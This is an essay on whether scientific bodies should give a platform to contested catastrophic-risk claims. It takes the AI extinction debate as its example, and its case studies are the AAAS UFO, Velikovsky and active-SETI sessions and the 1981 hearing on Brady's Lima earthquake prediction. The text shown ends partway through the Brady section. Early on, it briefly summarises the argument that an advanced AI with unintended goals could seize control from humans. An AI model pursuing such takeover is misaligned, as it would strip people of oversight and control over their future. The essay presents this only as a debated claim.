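# Should scientific societies give a platform to contested catastrophic-risk claims?

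## What it means for a scientific body to give a claim a platform

Scientific societies, conferences and journals don't have room for everyone who wants to speak or publish, so they have to choose. A platform is an opportunity to present a claim, such as a talk, a paper or a hearing, that one of these bodies controls and that outsiders can see it has granted. Most of these choices are routine, but they become hard when someone wants to argue that something could kill very many people and qualified researchers disagree about whether that is true.

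Suppose the programme committee of a large computer science conference has one slot left, and one of the proposals is a talk arguing that AI could end humanity. Some members think this is the most important subject in the field. Others think it is science fiction and would be embarrassed to see it on the programme. The committee cannot settle the question before its deadline, but it has to decide what to do with the slot, and members and journalists will read a judgement into whatever it decides.

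### What the speaker would be arguing

The AI extinction claim is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently deprive humans of control over their future. The usual argument starts with companies trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Nobody yet has a dependable way to give such systems the goals their makers intend. A system with different goals that was better than people at planning and science might take control, and people would not get another chance to correct the mistake.

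People who accept the claim differ widely in how confident they are of it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarizes his position. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% over the next few decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Guardian*.

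The best-known wording is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. In a single sentence, it calls on the world to treat reducing the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton; Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

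The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it alongside someone who puts it at 90%, so a signature shows that a scientist takes the danger seriously but little else about what they expect. The organisers more or less intended this. They explained in a preamble that people find such concerns hard to voice, and that the statement was meant to make it common knowledge how many experts shared them.

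Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the claim outright. He has "zero concerns" about extinction, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He gave his reasons in Seoul in October 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun argued that present systems mostly repeat what people already know, except in mathematics and software. He said that progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people. He also argued that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

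The remark about present systems barely weakens a claim about future ones, and software is a large exception because AI is software. The point about gradual progress matters more. If dangerous abilities arrive slowly enough for people to notice and fix faults, much of the case for extinction no longer holds. If they arrive too quickly for that, jets are a poor comparison, because engineers learned much of what they know about air safety from crashes.

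### From silence to an official statement

A scientific society can respond in several ways to a proposal to present a contested claim. It can reject the proposal without giving a public reason. It can publish a written rebuttal, which concedes that the claim deserves an answer but doesn't let the claimant present it. A formal hearing gives the claimant more of a platform. The claimant presents a case to experts the society has appointed, who ask questions and publish a verdict. This gives the claimant a real chance to make the case, while the society withholds its endorsement until the end.

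When referees approve a paper, they vouch that its argument is competent, but not that its conclusion is true. Some AI conferences accept position papers, in which authors argue for a view instead of reporting a new result. Organisers who stage a debate or panel vouch that the question is open and that these are the right people to discuss it. A keynote speaker addresses the whole conference, usually with nobody on stage to respond, and the audience will assume that the organisers think the field should listen. When a scientific body issues an official statement, it takes a position itself, in its members' name.

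This order is rough. Specialists may value a reviewed paper more than a seat on a panel, while journalists will notice the panel. A single event can also combine forms. In March 2026 Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted a public event on Soares's book, which Kestin and Soares (2026) describe in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35, using counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience had another 13. The event was between a keynote and a debate, since only Soares's side had an advocate on stage but Kestin challenged him.

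The same claim can carry different weight depending on where it is presented, and the philosopher Neil Levy (2019) offers an explanation in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*. He distinguishes evidence about a question from higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable a person or a belief is. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates £34 each while the other calculates £36. Neither has learned anything new about the prices, but each now has a reason to distrust their own sum. Levy thinks an invitation to speak is also higher-order evidence, because the organisers chose the speaker over other people, and their choice counts for more if they are prestigious. Someone who speaks from a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner has chosen himself, so his speaking there is not evidence that he is reliable.

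Levy concludes that a later rebuttal does not cancel the evidence an invitation provides. Even if an opponent refutes everything a climate sceptic said about the climate, the university still thought the sceptic worth inviting. Discovering how the speaker was chosen can weaken that evidence, for example if the speaker had given the university a large donation.

Refusing to host a claim gives it the least legitimacy only if nobody notices the refusal. A reader who commented on Levy's essay pointed out that a refusal is evidence too, and that a banned speaker can pose as a dissident truth-teller. Levy agreed, but added that creationists have sought debates with famous scientists just to say they had taken part. He said that whether a claim gains more legitimacy from a platform or from a refusal is partly an empirical question.

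Applying the argument to the committee's case raises a bigger difficulty. Levy objects to invitations that create misleading evidence, and to object on that ground, organisers need good reason to think the speaker is wrong. They have good reason with creationism. With the AI extinction claim, an audience would be right to infer from an invitation that some competent and sincere scientists believe it, but would be misled if it inferred from a keynote that the field broadly agrees. Levy's argument therefore bears more on what kind of platform to grant than on whether to grant one.

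### False balance needs a true balance to depart from

Opponents of a debate will probably call it false balance, which means presenting two positions as more equal in evidence or expert support than they are. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian 2025) gives an example. A newspaper reports that two art historians disagree about whether a painting is genuine. The reporter quotes both accurately but leaves out that one of them relied on a method that nearly all other art historians consider unreliable. A reader who knows nothing about art reasonably concludes that the question is open, since expert disagreement may be the only evidence lay readers have.

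Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, described the standard remedy in Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*. Reporters should still present more than one view, but they should also "find out where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies" and tell their audience. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, quotes similar guidance from the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, and from the American broadcaster NPR. According to Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage*, Steve Jones, who reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the Trust, called the idea "due weight".

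All of this assumes that someone can find out where expert opinion lies, because a charge of false balance depends on knowing the true balance. Expert agreement on human-caused climate change is about 97%, so the charge is easy to support there. NPR's rule for its journalists applies if the evidence "weighs heavily on one side", so it doesn't help an editor when the evidence is more evenly divided.

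Numbers also exist for the AI extinction claim, but they don't serve the same purpose. The AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, figures that Kestin and Soares cite for comparison. An organiser could truthfully announce either that the typical researcher thinks extinction is unlikely or that the typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance of human extinction or something nearly as bad, and audiences would react very differently to each. A debate between a believer and a denier has a related fault, because it sorts people into two camps when their views lie along a scale. It also isn't obvious that the opinions of people who build AI systems should count most, since the question is partly about forecasting and politics.

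### Asserting a danger and denying one

It helps to ask whether a disputed view asserts or denies a danger, and whether experts nearly agree or are divided.

| | Experts nearly agree | Experts are divided |
|---|---|---|
| **The disputed view asserts a danger** | The MMR scare: the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism | The AI extinction claim |
| **The disputed view denies a danger** | Climate denial | The claim that AI poses no risk of extinction |

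Much of the writing on false balance takes climate denial as its model. The remedy in that case is to state the consensus and give deniers little or no space. Because the consensus is also the cautious position, a society that turns away a climate denier runs little risk of overlooking a disaster.

The same remedy was right for MMR, but there the person turned away was the one giving the warning, so the case for turning him away depended on how good the evidence against him was. If that evidence had been thin, "most experts see no danger" would have been a poor reason to stop listening. Dunwoody's example of good practice in Nieman Reports is a 2005 story in *Science* about the fear that global warming could shut down the ocean currents that carry heat across the Atlantic. The reporter gave the views of scientists who still took a shutdown seriously, then made clear that most of those who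 knew the science expected a slowdown instead. This approach worked because there was a majority view to report.

The remedy works less well for the AI extinction claim. Leaving the claimant out would give the false impression that no serious scientist agrees with him. A weight-of-evidence statement would amount to "experts are divided", and Dunwoody reports that audiences already take balanced stories to mean that no one knows what is true. That conclusion would be closer to the truth here than it usually is. Equal time, the standard mistake with climate and vaccines, might be roughly fair. If a keynote by Hinton would overstate how far the field agrees with him, so would a keynote by LeCun. The second problem is easy to overlook because a speaker who promises that there is nothing to fear doesn't look like a risk to the programme.

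People also dispute whether a given question is open or closed. Wendy Xin (2026), in *Not up for debate?*, borrows the term "tipping issue" for a question that some people consider open and others closed, and the AI extinction claim fits. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", which is how people talk about closed questions. The signatories of the 2023 statement disagree. Xin argues that a question's status should not decide whether it gets a platform. Even on a closed question, a refusal can feed the suspicion that politics drives academic judgement, and a carefully moderated exchange may do less damage. On an open question there can still be reasons to refuse, because some speakers stigmatise others and so drive them out of the discussion. Stigma has little bearing on a talk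 about AI, but the suspicion of political bias is more relevant, since members who think the question closed still have to deal with a public that may not.

### False alarms and missed warnings

The committee can err by giving weight to a danger that is not real (a false alarm) or by setting aside one that is (a missed warning).

A false alarm damages the society's reputation, and it harms other people too. When a scare leads parents to refuse a vaccine, their children catch measles. An imaginary danger also draws attention away from real ones. Marcus makes this complaint about AI, which he says already does harm; in his view, the constant talk of doom has made things worse. A missed warning mostly harms people who had no part in the committee's decision. If the warning was about extinction, missing it harms everyone, and nobody is left to hold the committee to account. Committee members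 therefore have a personal reason to fear a false alarm more, since they would be alive to face the ridicule. A broadcaster looking for an audience may be more willing to risk one.

Hinton defends his warning by pointing to how bad it would be to miss the risk. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of overturning. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research, and that a number does not become scientific because a scientist gives it. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. Huang seems right about the number, though a risk that nobody can measure may still be large. The car comparison works without an exact number as long as the chance is too big to ignore, but it gives no reason to think the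 chance is that big.

Arithmetic shows why the committee needs such a reason. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *M* the harm from a missed warning that a hearing would have helped to prevent. A hearing is worth granting when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 999 times *F*, any probability above one in a thousand is enough.

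That is a sensible argument for listening early when there is some evidence of the danger. But the threshold falls towards zero as *M* grows, so someone with no evidence could get the slot by predicting enough deaths. A committee that wants to hear real warnings without hearing every unfounded one has to consider the claimant's evidence and whether anyone competent has checked it, as well as the size of the disaster.

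## Sessions on flying saucers and colliding planets at a scientific society, 1969 and 1974

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) is a large general scientific society and the publisher of *Science*. In 1969 it gave a platform to people who took flying saucers seriously, and in 1974 to a man who thought Venus had nearly hit the Earth. Neither claim warned of a coming disaster, but the organisers and their opponents argued at length, mostly by letter, about whether a society should host such people at all, and we can look at what happened afterwards. In 2015 the society gave a platform to another contested claim, this time one that concerned everybody's survival.

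### The flying saucer symposium

In April 1968 Thornton Page, an astronomer at Wesleyan University, proposed a symposium on unidentified flying objects (UFOs) for that year's AAAS meeting. His co-organiser was the astronomer Carl Sagan. Page argued that the public cared about UFOs, that most scientists sneered at the subject without knowing much about it, and that the few who had studied it disagreed. The fullest account of what followed is Project 1947's *The 1969 AAAS UFO Symposium*, which draws on the participants' letters.

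The planners did not believe that UFOs were visitors from space. Philip Morrison, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said nobody had shown him a truly anomalous case. Walter Orr Roberts, the AAAS president, hoped to use UFOs to get the public's attention and then teach people some science. Page assured Morrison that by the time he spoke, the case for visitors from space would already have been refuted.

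They also wanted to discuss a report that the Air Force had commissioned from the University of Colorado. Edward Condon, the physicist who led the study, concluded that 21 years of work on UFOs had added nothing to scientific knowledge. Physics Today's *Condon Study Rebuts UFOs; Critics Offer Own Version* presented both his conclusion and his critics' objections. The report came out in January 1969. Sagan had postponed the symposium for a year, partly to wait for it and partly to let tempers cool.

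When *Science* announced the symposium in August 1969, Condon told Roberts that he would boycott the entire annual meeting if it went ahead. He said he had no objection to a fair discussion of controversial ideas but thought one impossible with UFO enthusiasts. "The ignorant will be misled", he wrote, and the intelligent would think the AAAS had gone crazy. He sent his protest to the board and most of the invited speakers, along with supporting letters from two colleagues. One of them, the astronomer C. D. Shane, compared the plan to a symposium on astrology or on Velikovsky. In October Condon copied a five-page letter to a list of officials that included Vice-President Spiro Agnew. Page took this as an attempt to get the meeting stopped, but Condon said he only wanted to warn the government against funding UFO research.

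Donald Menzel, a Harvard astronomer who had written two books on flying saucers, objected mainly to the other guests. He refused to appear with James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona who thought UFOs deserved serious study, and advised Page to cancel if he was afraid of looking one-sided. Page suggested holding several panels so that the organisers could tell Condon and Menzel that McDonald was not on the one about UFOs ("a bit devilish, but it might work"). He also sent each invitee a draft programme with the others' names cut out. Menzel finally agreed to speak for an hour or for as long as McDonald and J. Allen Hynek put together, whichever was longer. Hynek, an astronomer with long experience of the Air Force's UFO cases, complained that sceptics like Morrison had never investigated any.

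The boycott made the panel less balanced. One Harvard astronomer withdrew after reading Condon's letters, and the Air Force declined to send anyone. Menzel then protested that he would have to face the believers almost alone. Philip Klass, an aviation journalist and committed debunker, was eager to speak, but in 1968 the organisers had offered him at most 12 minutes when he expected McDonald and Hynek to get at least 45. In 1969 Page told Klass it was too late, but sent someone else a last-minute invitation the same day. The sceptics' complaint about balance was therefore fair, although they had partly caused the imbalance themselves.

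Sixteen scientists took part in the AAAS symposium on UFOs, held in Boston on 26 and 27 December 1969. Snow kept McDonald away on the first day, and Roberts read Menzel's paper aloud because Menzel's doctor was worried about his heart. At Menzel's suggestion, the AAAS handled the press itself, since McDonald often gave his papers to reporters. Sagan and Page published the proceedings in 1972 as *UFOs: A Scientific Debate*.

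Condon's fears did not come true. According to Project 1947, there were no mass resignations, the public did not take the symposium for an endorsement, and about as many academics worked on UFOs afterwards as before. Nobody surveyed the audience, so this evidence rules out only a large effect. The lack of a visible effect also counts against the organisers, who had promised significant public education. The Air Force had announced days before the symposium that it was closing its UFO project, so interest in the subject may have been falling anyway.

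### How astronomers helped to sell *Worlds in Collision*

Immanuel Velikovsky was a Russian-born psychoanalyst who came to America in 1939. In *Worlds in Collision* he argued that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, that Venus had passed close to the Earth within recorded history, and that scripture and myth describe the catastrophes that followed. Astronomers thought this was physically absurd. They were especially annoyed that Macmillan had published the book, because it had a distinguished scientific list and sold many textbooks to their universities.

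On 18 January 1950 Harlow Shapley, an astronomer at the Harvard College Observatory, wrote to Macmillan about a rumour that it might drop the book. He called this the first sane development in the whole business, but added that "what books you publish is of course no affair of mine". James Putnam, who had worked on the book at Macmillan, replied that it was about to go to press, and that Macmillan was presenting it as a theory scholars ought to know about, not as a scientific publication. Shapley wrote back that he would be interested to hear in a year whether the firm's reputation had suffered. He meant this more strongly than he put it, and George Brett, also of Macmillan, thanked him for "waving the red flag".

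The Velikovsky Archive's *The Macmillan Co. & Related Correspondence* records that more letters from scientists arrived in February. Talk of boycotting Macmillan's textbooks persuaded the company to hand *Worlds in Collision* to Doubleday, which had no textbook business to threaten, according to Times Higher Education's *The Pseudoscience Wars*, a review of the historian Michael Gordin's book of that name.

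The size of the campaign is in dispute. *Ideas in Collision* (2014), another review of Gordin, calls the mass boycott by hundreds of scientists something of a myth. According to the review, most critics objected only that Macmillan had promoted the book as science, and few complained once Doubleday had it. If so, the quarrel was more about which platform Velikovsky should have than about silencing him. His supporters disagreed, and threatening a publisher's income is an unattractive way to object to how a book is labelled.

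An officer of the American Astronomical Society had suggested an official protest to Macmillan. In a letter to the newspaper editor Ted Thackrey, Shapley said he had opposed the idea because a protest would only bring Velikovsky more publicity and because "freedom to publish is a basic freedom". Thackrey replied by asking how Shapley reconciled that with his own two letters to Macmillan. Shapley's letter to Thackrey and the reply are both in the Velikovsky Archive.

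According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *The day Venus hit the Earth*, Gordin thinks Velikovsky's book gained attention and appeal partly because real scientists denounced it so loudly. Sales are consistent with this. The London Review of Books cites an estimate from the late 1970s of millions of copies, and places Velikovsky's books in most American college dormitories by the late 1960s and 1970s. But the magazine publicity had begun before the book was out, and Shapley was partly reacting to it. The student following came more than fifteen years later, when distrust of authority was in fashion. The pressure on Macmillan probably didn't create Velikovsky's readership, but it gave his readers a partly true story of persecution, which they were still telling a quarter of a century later.

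### Velikovsky gets his hearing

Roberts, who had helped to plan the UFO symposium, also suggested the next one. He proposed it in a July 1972 letter to the editor of *Pensée*, a magazine sympathetic to Velikovsky, after reading its first issue. *Velikovsky's Challenge to Science*, a page on the pro-Velikovsky site velikovsky.info, reproduces the official programme, which listed questions about how the scientific establishment had dealt with his work and whether a non-scientist could still contribute to science. Those questions were generous, but the society wanted to dispute Velikovsky's challenge, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Some Should Not Be Heard* (1977).

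The event took place in San Francisco on 25 February 1974, with six speakers across a morning and an evening session. Velikovsky spoke in his own defence, and Sagan was his main opponent. Sagan said that "where Velikovsky is original he is very likely wrong", and that where he was right, others had made the same point earlier. velikovsky.info's *Carl Sagan* quotes him telling the audience that he would read only about a third of his paper, which was far too long to deliver in full. A rewritten and expanded version appeared three years later in the book *Scientists Confront Velikovsky*.

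That book contained papers by Sagan and three other speakers and a new chapter by a NASA astronomer, but nothing by Velikovsky. He had finished an essay for it in April 1976 and then pulled out. In a note to Velikovsky's *Afterword*, the editors blame restrictive conditions, broken promises and "rigged arrangements". That is his side's version, but the outcome was awkward whoever was at fault, because the society had invited him to debate his critics and the lasting record contained only their papers.

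Velikovsky's supporters published their own record of the symposium. Lynn Rose transcribed the tapes verbatim in *Transcripts of the Morning and Evening Sessions of the A.A.A.S. Symposium*, and the journal *Kronos* published a rival volume and then a reply to the official one. They also wrote about errors in the case against him. The astronomer Robert Jastrow, who covered the event, said Velikovsky had caught Sagan in "a major scientific boner", a remark repeated on the sympathetic site velikovsky.info. In a letter to *Physics Today*, a reader conceded that Sagan's errors did not make Velikovsky right, but argued that if this was the best refutation available, the subject should stay open. The magazine was still printing letters under the heading *Sagan versus Velikovsky* in 1980.

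Velikovsky's following eventually shrank. Only one of the periodicals that grew up around his ideas still appears, according to a review of Gordin's book in the American Physical Society's newsletter. The reasons given in the review have little to do with the San Francisco session. Radiocarbon dates ruled out Velikovsky's version of ancient history, and the movement attracted people with theories of their own, whom he wanted both to control and to keep at a distance. He died in 1979. There is no good evidence that the session won or lost him followers. It clearly did not end the complaint that scientists had treated him unfairly, although ending that complaint was one of the better reasons for holding it.

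### A debate about calling out to the stars

Since 1960 astronomers have listened for radio signals from other civilisations, a search known as SETI. Some also want to send signals. The objection is that a message might reveal our location to something dangerous.

On 13 February 2015, the AAAS held a ninety-minute session in San Jose on whether to send signals to possible extraterrestrial civilisations. Its official programme, *Active SETI* (2015), raised the possibility of "a significant risk to all humanity" and mentioned Stephen Hawking's warning that Columbus's arrival had turned out badly for Native Americans. Douglas Vakoch of the SETI Institute argued for transmitting, and the science-fiction writer David Brin argued for waiting. An astrobiologist and a federal appeals judge joined them for a panel discussion.

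*Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*, in The Space Review, describes the best argument against worrying, which the SETI researcher Seth Shostak made at a press conference the day before. He pointed out that the Earth already leaks radio, television and radar signals. Receivers like ours, 100 light-years away, would need to be between a hundred and a million times more sensitive to detect them. But our receivers improve about a hundredfold each century, so even the larger gap would close in three centuries, and anyone capable of harming us is probably further ahead than that and so can already detect us. Brin replied that the leakage is far too faint. Shostak's argument also assumes that all other civilisations progress as ours recently has, and a strong signal aimed at a particular star might be noticed where leakage would not be.

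Brin called the field one "where opinion rules". There were no data about aliens for a debate to misrepresent, so giving each side one speaker was hard to fault as false balance. The choice of people is easier to criticise, because the organiser, the moderator and the speaker in favour of transmitting all came from the SETI Institute. Brin (2015) complained in his abstract that experts in anthropology, biology and human history had never tested the other side's assurances, and the programme listed no anthropologist or historian.

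National Geographic's *If it's too late for Earth to hide* reported several heated exchanges at the session, but Brin asked much less of the audience than Velikovsky had. Velikovsky wanted astronomers to accept a new history of the solar system. Brin and his allies, who included Elon Musk, wanted a worldwide discussion before anyone sent a message to aliens, and a platform was part of that request. Someone could think hostile aliens very unlikely and still agree to this, because waiting would do little harm.

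### When is it right to refuse?

Condon complained in 1969 that a debate would give "AAAS sponsorship to scientific chicanery". He was getting at a point Levy made fifty years later, that an invitation gives a speaker credibility that an opponent on the same stage cannot remove. Only facts about how the host chose the speaker can remove it.

One remedy is to announce why the speaker was invited. Page explained privately to Condon that the symposium had to "exhibit the other side" in order to correct public misconceptions. Had he said so from the platform, nobody could have mistaken McDonald's invitation for a compliment, but it would also have looked like an ambush, which is roughly what Velikovsky's supporters thought had happened in 1974. A society that already doubts a speaker's claims lends him credibility if it hides those doubts, but makes the hearing look prejudged if it announces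 them.

Simpson and Srinivasan (2018), in *No Platforming*, defend refusal on different grounds. They argue that a university differs from a public square because it cannot produce knowledge unless its experts decide who gets a doctorate, whose paper is published and what goes on the syllabus. Free speech entitles a crank to talk, but not to teach or publish in a journal. Turning away a Holocaust denier or an oil lobbyist who misrepresents climate science therefore supports academic freedom, as long as the decision rests on the standards of the relevant discipline. The same principle protects unpopular experts. If most economists reject a colleague's views on welfare but accept that she is competent, students who block her talk are overriding the discipline's judgement.

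Simpson and Srinivasan are writing about universities, but learned societies also exist to apply standards of competence. By their test, the AAAS could justifiably have refused Velikovsky. McDonald's case is closer to the economist's, since he was a working atmospheric physicist discussing things people see in the sky, and Menzel's word "crackpot" does not settle whether McDonald was competent. Simpson and Srinivasan acknowledge that the test gives no clear answer when experts disagree about who is competent or when several disciplines have a claim to the question. The 2015 debate was such a case, because no discipline studies the intentions of aliens.

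In *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to “Disciplinary Competence”*, the mathematician and physicist Alan Sokal (2026) doubts that agreement within a discipline is enough to justify excluding a speaker. He compares Western biology departments, which do not invite creationists, with Soviet ones, which did not invite geneticists when Trofim Lysenko ran the subject under Stalin. The recognised experts agreed in both cases, but only the Western agreement came out of a long and open argument. Sokal wants gatekeepers to judge a speaker's methods and evidence and ignore the conclusion. He also thinks one competent discipline should be able to host a speaker whom another rejects. His concern matters more for people who assert a danger than for most dissenters, because a field's leading experts may have careers and money invested in the thing said to be dangerous.

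Sokal also draws on John Stuart Mill, who gave four reasons in *On Liberty* (1859) for letting people hear opinions that seem wrong. The opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget why they disagree, and their own view eventually becomes a dead dogma. Mill wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", and that people should hear the other side from someone who believes it. On this view, Sagan's mistake in 1974 was a reason to welcome the debate, because it took a motivated opponent to point out that his argument for the right conclusion was a bad one.

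Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, offer some evidence for Mill's preference for real believers. In one small experiment, 47 people discussed compensation for an injury, an insurance-style dispute, with a dissenter who followed a script. Those who thought the dissenter was sincere came up with more thoughts on both sides than those who had been told he was playing devil's advocate, although the arguments were identical. Their better point is that people judge arguments against their own strong views badly, so a gatekeeper's "we already know this is false" is least reliable where feelings run highest. Condon's letters illustrate the danger, since by October he was writing more about his opponents' integrity than their data.

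Peters and Nottelmann develop a point Levy had conceded, that refusing a speaker is also evidence. A refusal suggests that the institution's beliefs have not faced their strongest critics, or that politics decided who could speak, which gives people a reason to trust its other conclusions less. Levy (2019), in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, claims only that misleading invitations provide a "powerful consideration" for refusing. Peters and Nottelmann answer that nobody has weighed the harm of such invitations against the harm of refusing, and conclude that hosts face a real dilemma.

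Peters and Nottelmann are right that nobody has weighed the harm of giving a platform against the harm of refusing one, but how likely each harm is depends on the case. Scientific societies often turn down proposals without outsiders noticing. A refusal sends a strong signal when it is public, when it follows an invitation, or when outsiders appear to have forced it. Outsiders did appear to force the decision in Macmillan's case. Peters and Nottelmann also accept that a crank can take over a lecture more easily than a discussion with an expert. The AAAS included experts in its 1969 and 1974 sessions but appointed nobody to judge who had the better case, and after the Velikovsky session each side published its own answer. Formal hearings by expert councils are designed to supply a verdict.

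## Two earthquake predictions: Lima in 1981 and New Madrid in 1990

One such council met in Golden, Colorado, on 26 and 27 January 1981 to question Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines who had predicted that a giant earthquake would strike off Lima, Peru, later that year. Nine years later the same council had to decide how to respond to Iben Browning, who was not a seismologist and had predicted a large earthquake in Missouri. It declined to look at his prediction until very late and did not give him a hearing. In both cases many people stayed frightened until the predicted dates had passed.

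### From mine shafts to Lima

Brady studied rock bursts, in which the rock around a deep mine shaft suddenly shatters. Hough (2010), in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction*, explains how this work led Brady to predict an earthquake in Peru. Brady believed that tiny fractures become more frequent before a burst and then die away. He also believed that rock fails the same way at every scale, so small earthquakes should follow the same pattern before a large one. Looking back at the records, he found this pattern in the years before the 1971 earthquake at Sylmar, California.

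In October 1974 an earthquake of magnitude 8.1 killed 78 people near Lima. The aftershocks stopped abruptly in November, and Brady took this as a sign that a much larger earthquake was coming. In August 1977 he predicted one of magnitude 8.4 for late 1980. By June 1978 he expected a magnitude of about 9.2 in late 1981, which would release about sixteen times as much energy as an 8.4. William Spence of the US Geological Survey (USGS) supported him, mainly by arguing that the fault off Peru could produce an earthquake that large.

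Most of the USGS experts were unconvinced. At a meeting in May 1979 they pointed out that Brady had never published his full theory, let alone evidence that it worked. Paul Krumpe, the science adviser to the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, left the same meeting persuaded. He seems to have counted the theory's difficulty in Brady's favour, telling his director that several USGS scientists had admitted they could not follow Brady, and that the equations were "exceptionally complex and very difficult to understand".

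Nobody challenged Brady in public, and Rob Wesson of the USGS gave one reason in a letter of April 1980. He asked, "Who wants to state that there will be no large earthquake in Peru" in the next few years? Peru has large earthquakes anyway, and if one had struck by chance, anyone who had dismissed Brady's prediction would have seemed partly to blame for the deaths. These scientists had good reason to fear a missed warning, while a conference committee has more reason to fear the embarrassment of a false alarm.

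The news leaked to the Peruvian press in late 1979, after a briefing for government agencies. Officials said nothing, hoping to avoid unrest. The philosophers Sol and Turan (2004), in *The Ethics of Earthquake Prediction*, think this was a serious mistake, because it left people with rumours and no idea how little support the prediction had. Peru was about to hold a free election after twelve years of military rule, and journalists suspected the government of wanting an excuse to stay in power. In February 1980 the head of the Peruvian Red Cross asked the United States for emergency supplies. His list also leaked, and newspapers noticed that it included 100,000 body bags.

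### Two days in Golden

The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council advises the USGS on whether predictions are scientifically sound. Science News' *Quake Prediction Council Set Up* (1976) announced such a body that October, but USGS's *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)* traces the council to a 1980 law, which probably formalized an existing panel. The council had little experience with hearings. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist who sat on it in 1981 and became its chairman in 1984, recalled in an interview with Genuth (1994), *Lynn Sykes*, that it had met only once before he took over, to consider Brady's prediction.

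The Peruvian government had asked for the evaluation. The council's chairman, Clarence Allen, had discussed the prediction with American reporters in late 1980, which made it international news by the time the council met. Sol and Turan say that Brady and Spence then felt free to give interviews too. Television crews came to the hearing.

Brady had expected to spend the full two days explaining his prediction. Allen offered him and Spence five hours between them, in uninterrupted one-hour blocks. That was long for a scientific meeting, but nobody on the council had seen the theory Brady presented. He had changed it since his published papers, and it involved magnetic forces, thermodynamics and an equation that he compared to Einstein's. When he reached "cosmological horizons", Allen stopped him because "no one is understanding what is going on". Allen also complained that Brady had known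 about the meeting for months and sent nothing ahead. James Savage, another member, advised him to explain himself better or move on to something they could understand. According to Hough, by the end of the day every member had decided that the theory could not support a prediction, and Sykes flew home.

The next morning's *Rocky Mountain News* described Brady's "elaborate mathematical formulas," reported that the panel had admitted it couldn't understand them, and quoted Krumpe as saying, "It might as well be Einstein up there." Experts who say they cannot follow a speaker usually mean it as a criticism, but here it looked like an admission that the speaker was beyond them, which suited a familiar story about a young genius and his plodding elders.

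The council members were annoyed, and on the second day they were much less polite. They repeatedly pressed Brady for equations. When he hedged about writing down the simplest case of his horizons, Wesson asked how anyone could be sure he wasn't getting the prediction from *The Tibetan Book of the Dead*. James Rice, attending as a consultant, explained the problem more usefully. He said scientists already understood a good deal about how materials fracture, and he was trying to connect Brady's ideas to that knowledge.

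Under questioning, Brady eventually wrote down a simple equation in which the warning pattern lasts longer in proportion to the size of the coming earthquake. He had already said that the pattern lasted about eight years before Sylmar. The pattern off Peru had been running for only seven, yet he was predicting a far larger earthquake, which by his equation should have needed far more time. Brady replied that temperature and other factors also mattered. "I guess that is why we need the equation", said Wesson. The questioners in Golden could keep asking until it was obvious that Brady had no good answer, whereas a speaker at the AAAS sessions on UFOs and Velikovsky could leave a question like this unanswered.

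After a private discussion, the council concluded that nobody could rule out a major earthquake on a given day, but that Brady had shown its members nothing "that lends substance to the predicted times, locations, and magnitudes". They added that they were judging the theory "insofar as presented". This qualification was fair, but it allowed Brady's supporters to say that the council had never understood the theory.

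Brady was mostly to blame for this, although the council could have insisted on a written theory by a fixed date and postponed the hearing if none arrived. When Sykes became chairman, he required presenters to bring a written summary and let the council copy their figures, and the USGS published these with the minutes. He had noticed that predictions tend to change over time, so a record of the original statements was useful. He also thought that Brady's case had taken up too much of at least fifteen scientists' time.

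### Why Lima stayed afraid

The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* reported the news in March 1981 under a headline that Peru could now relax, but Peruvians did not. When John Filson, a USGS official, flew to Lima in June, he found a front-page story about Brady in every newspaper each day of his visit. Property prices had fallen sharply, his hotel had about a third of its usual bookings, and many people who could afford it had left for the weekend. The American ambassador's cook had gone home to be with her family.

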